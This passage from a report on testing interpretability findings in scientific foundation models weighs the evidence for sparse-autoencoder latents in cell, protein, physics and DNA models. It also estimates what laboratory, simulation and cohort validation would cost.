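Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the dictionaries. The result and his companion study of the two models' attention both fit that conclusion, but the test lacks a positive control. On average, fewer than three latents responded to each gene, TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, and 20 cells is a small sample. If the raw expression data from the same cells don't reveal a transcription factor's targets either, no dictionary could have passed the test. Running the same enrichment test on the raw data would show whether they do, and wouldn't need a GPU.

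The test cost little because other people had already done the experiment. At the speed assumed throughout this report, an H100 would run the 2,000 treated cells through Geneformer in about six seconds. Kendiukhov worked on Apple hardware and had no outside funding.

### A more favourable study of cell models

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers the models Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation. It reports that latents affect what the models do, and that changing them can reduce unwanted technical effects (differences caused by how a laboratory handled the cells) while preserving the main biological signal.

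This doesn't contradict the atlas, because separating a laboratory's technical effects from a cell's biology doesn't require knowing which gene controls which. The workshop paper also gives good examples of latents that describe the model accurately but not the biology of cells. A latent for a technical effect can be stable across seeds and causally important, but a biologist would be wrong to take it for a property of cells.

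Researchers can test the dictionary method itself on simulated data. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, generated data from known variables and checked whether SAEs could recover them. Because those variables are known exactly, a failure can't come from a gap in a database. Success shows that the method can work on similar data, but a feature from a real cell model could still be wrong.

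### Published measurements of proteins

Protein researchers have more data. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes thousands of variants of one protein and measures how well each works. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* uses 177 such datasets to test how well the activation of each ESM-2 latent tracks the importance of each residue, measured by the average damage from mutating it. The best latent for each dataset had a median rank correlation of 0.41, against 0.33 for a standard SAE.

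Those two numbers are hard to interpret because the dictionary had 40,960 latents to choose from. On a protein of 100 residues, the best of 1,000 unrelated latents would reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. The result for latent 8824 is more convincing, since this one latent had a median correlation of 0.36 across the datasets.

In the same study, researchers used stability measurements from 70% of 412 protein domains to select 1,404 latents associated with stability. They then predicted the effects of mutations in the held-out domains, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the training domains. The median correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 across the full set. Part of the gain must come from the stability data, which ESM-2 never had, but the selected latents clearly work on unfamiliar proteins too. The researchers also designed domains to be more stable,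 but assessed them only by computer.

A team with a new finding should look for data like these first. The main work is matching the dataset's residue numbering to the model's. The data may not cover the proteins that matter most to the project.

### Simulation as the outside test

A physical simulation can sometimes replace a measurement that nobody has made. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) fine-tuned the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 on the measured melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies (small antibodies related to those of camels and llamas). They trained a dictionary on the fine-tuned model and found latents that predicted a high or low melting temperature. Some marked residues that biologists already knew were important, such as a cysteine in a bond that holds the protein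 together. Others pointed to possible new stabilising mutations.

They tested nine mutations with free energy perturbation, a simulation that gradually turns one amino acid into another and calculates the change in folding energy. The direction of the change matched the dictionary's prediction for eight of the nine. Random guesses would match eight or more only 2% of the time, but that figure assumes the mutations are independent, and these came from just three nanobodies, often from neighbouring positions.

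The sizes of the effects agreed less well. In one nanobody, the mutation with the largest predicted rise in melting temperature (2.07°C) had the smallest energy gain of the three tested. Another mutation in that nanobody had a calculated energy change of −8.89 kcal/mol, far more than a single stabilising mutation normally achieves. The simulation may be wrong there, and it also started from a predicted structure. Murakami and colleagues made no new laboratory measurements, and they reasonably describe the calculations as supporting the plausibility of selected hypotheses.

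These simulations need more computing than the interpretability work. If each of the 20 stages of a mutation ran for one nanosecond in both directions, the nine mutations would take about 430 nanoseconds, including time for the system to settle. Assuming one GPU can simulate 100 nanoseconds a day, that is about 100 GPU-hours, or $300, compared with about $110 for all the GPU time in the running example so far.

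Findings are much easier to test in physics, because researchers often know the equations. If a latent in Walrus seems to represent the point at which a shear flow becomes unstable, a team can run an ordinary fluid solver just above and below that point and see whether the flow behaves as predicted. The team can also change one variable at a time in the solver, which is rarely possible in a cell. For PolarBERT, a team can use simulated neutrinos, whose true direction is known. But most of these models learned from simulations, so a new simulation tests the finding only against the same equations. A mistake in the simulated ice around IceCube, for example, would affect both the model and the test, and only real detector data could expose it.

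### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is the best-documented attempt to turn an interpretability finding into a medical hypothesis. The paper is about Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente that reads DNA together with methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood and wanted to know what the predictions depended on.

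Goodfire trained a BatchTopK dictionary on the last layer and used gradients to find which latents drove the classification. Nine latents accounted for most of it, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier work on Alzheimer's disease had focused on methylation.

Goodfire then tested the hypothesis that fragment length alone could identify patients. The test didn't use Pleiades, only a simple logistic regression on seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome. Of these 2,478 candidate measurements, the researchers kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resampled training sets. The training data came from 81 people in Oxford, about half with the disease and matched for age and sex. The test data came from 25 people in another cohort, OPTIMA.

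| Information used | AUC in the 25 test subjects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The main strength of this test is its separate cohort, because an artifact of how one study handled its blood samples is unlikely to recur in another. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length works better than methylation. Narrowing the interval for fragment length to about ±0.05 would require roughly 325 people, half of them patients.

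As a further control, Goodfire applied its final classifier to a Parkinson's disease dataset, where it scored 0.51, no better than chance. The signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease, or the classifier may not work outside the two original cohorts, so testing it on a new Alzheimer's cohort would be more informative.

Goodfire says that fragment length may track the disease or may only correlate with something else, and that finding out requires experiments. It says validation in larger cohorts is under way, and no other group seems to have repeated the result. According to Goodfire's account of the collaboration, Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test any experimentally. Interpretability shortened that list. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, so somebody might have tried it for Alzheimer's disease without interpreting a model,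 but they would have had no particular reason to try it first.

### Proteins designed by steering

A protein designed by increasing a latent's activation should be an ideal test, because a laboratory can make it and check whether it has the intended property. Several groups have designed such proteins, but published laboratory measurements of them are rare, if any exist.

Most of the evidence consists of scores from other models. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that fixing the values of some latents and removing others increased predicted enzyme activity. Liu and colleagues steered a protein model towards seven biological concepts, such as "response to bacterium", then predicted the structures of the new sequences and measured their similarity to proteins with the concept. They say only that similar structures may share a function. *FoldSAE* applies steering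 to RFdiffusion, which designs protein backbones, and reports control over the type of folding and how much of the surface is exposed. For projects with only a few measured variants, *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-NN Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) reports that steering gave the fittest variants in 83% of cases compared with using ESM-2 alone.

A predicted score usually exaggerates the gain. If a predictor's errors vary as much as the true differences between proteins, and a team keeps the highest-scoring of many designs, about half of that design's apparent advantage will be prediction error and won't appear in laboratory tests. Steering can make this worse by producing sequences unlike any in the predictor's training data.

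Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMFold2 produced protein binders against five targets in cancer and immunology, and that the binders attached strongly in laboratory tests. These results are good evidence that the design system, which relies on ESMC, works. They don't test whether the latents in ESMC's dictionaries are named correctly, because designing the binders didn't require the dictionaries.

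### What an outside test costs

For the running example, a fair laboratory test would start with ten proteins from different families that strongly activate the zinc-binding latent but have no record of binding zinc, and ten controls that have similar cysteines but don't activate it. A laboratory would make all 20 proteins and measure the zinc in each without knowing which were controls. It would also make a version of each of the first ten with the marked cysteine replaced by serine, to check that the latent identifies the right residue. If seven of the ten predicted proteins bound zinc and only one control did, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02).

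That is 30 proteins, which would cost more than the project's GPU time at any price above $4 each, and the real price is far higher. None of the studies above gives a price, so the table uses guesses of $1,000 per protein for DNA, production, purification and measurement, and three months for the work. A laboratory with its own equipment might pay much less for materials. The other rows are also planning estimates.

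| Test | Working days | Other costs | Total | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published measurements | 5 | Under $10 | $4,000 | 1–2 weeks |
| Expert review of 20 findings, one hour each | 2.5 | – | $2,000 | 1 week |
| Simulation of nine mutations | 5 | $300 | $4,300 | 2–3 weeks |
| Zinc measurements on 30 proteins | 15 | $30,000 | $42,000 | 3 months |

Expert review is the cheapest check, but it can't confirm anything new. A specialist can recognise a known result, suggest a confounder or reject an impossible mechanism, so it is worth consulting one before paying a laboratory. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* treats predictive latents with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms, and expert opinion is least able to settle hypotheses of this kind.

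Reasonably cheap tests therefore exist for many questions about proteins and fluids. In cell biology, they exist only where somebody has already run a large experiment. K562 cells are unusually well covered, but a finding about a rare type of neuron might need a new CRISPRi screen. Disease markers take even longer to test. A team can sometimes buy or borrow stored samples from a second cohort, if the hospital collected the right kind, but following healthy people until some of them develop Alzheimer's disease takes years.
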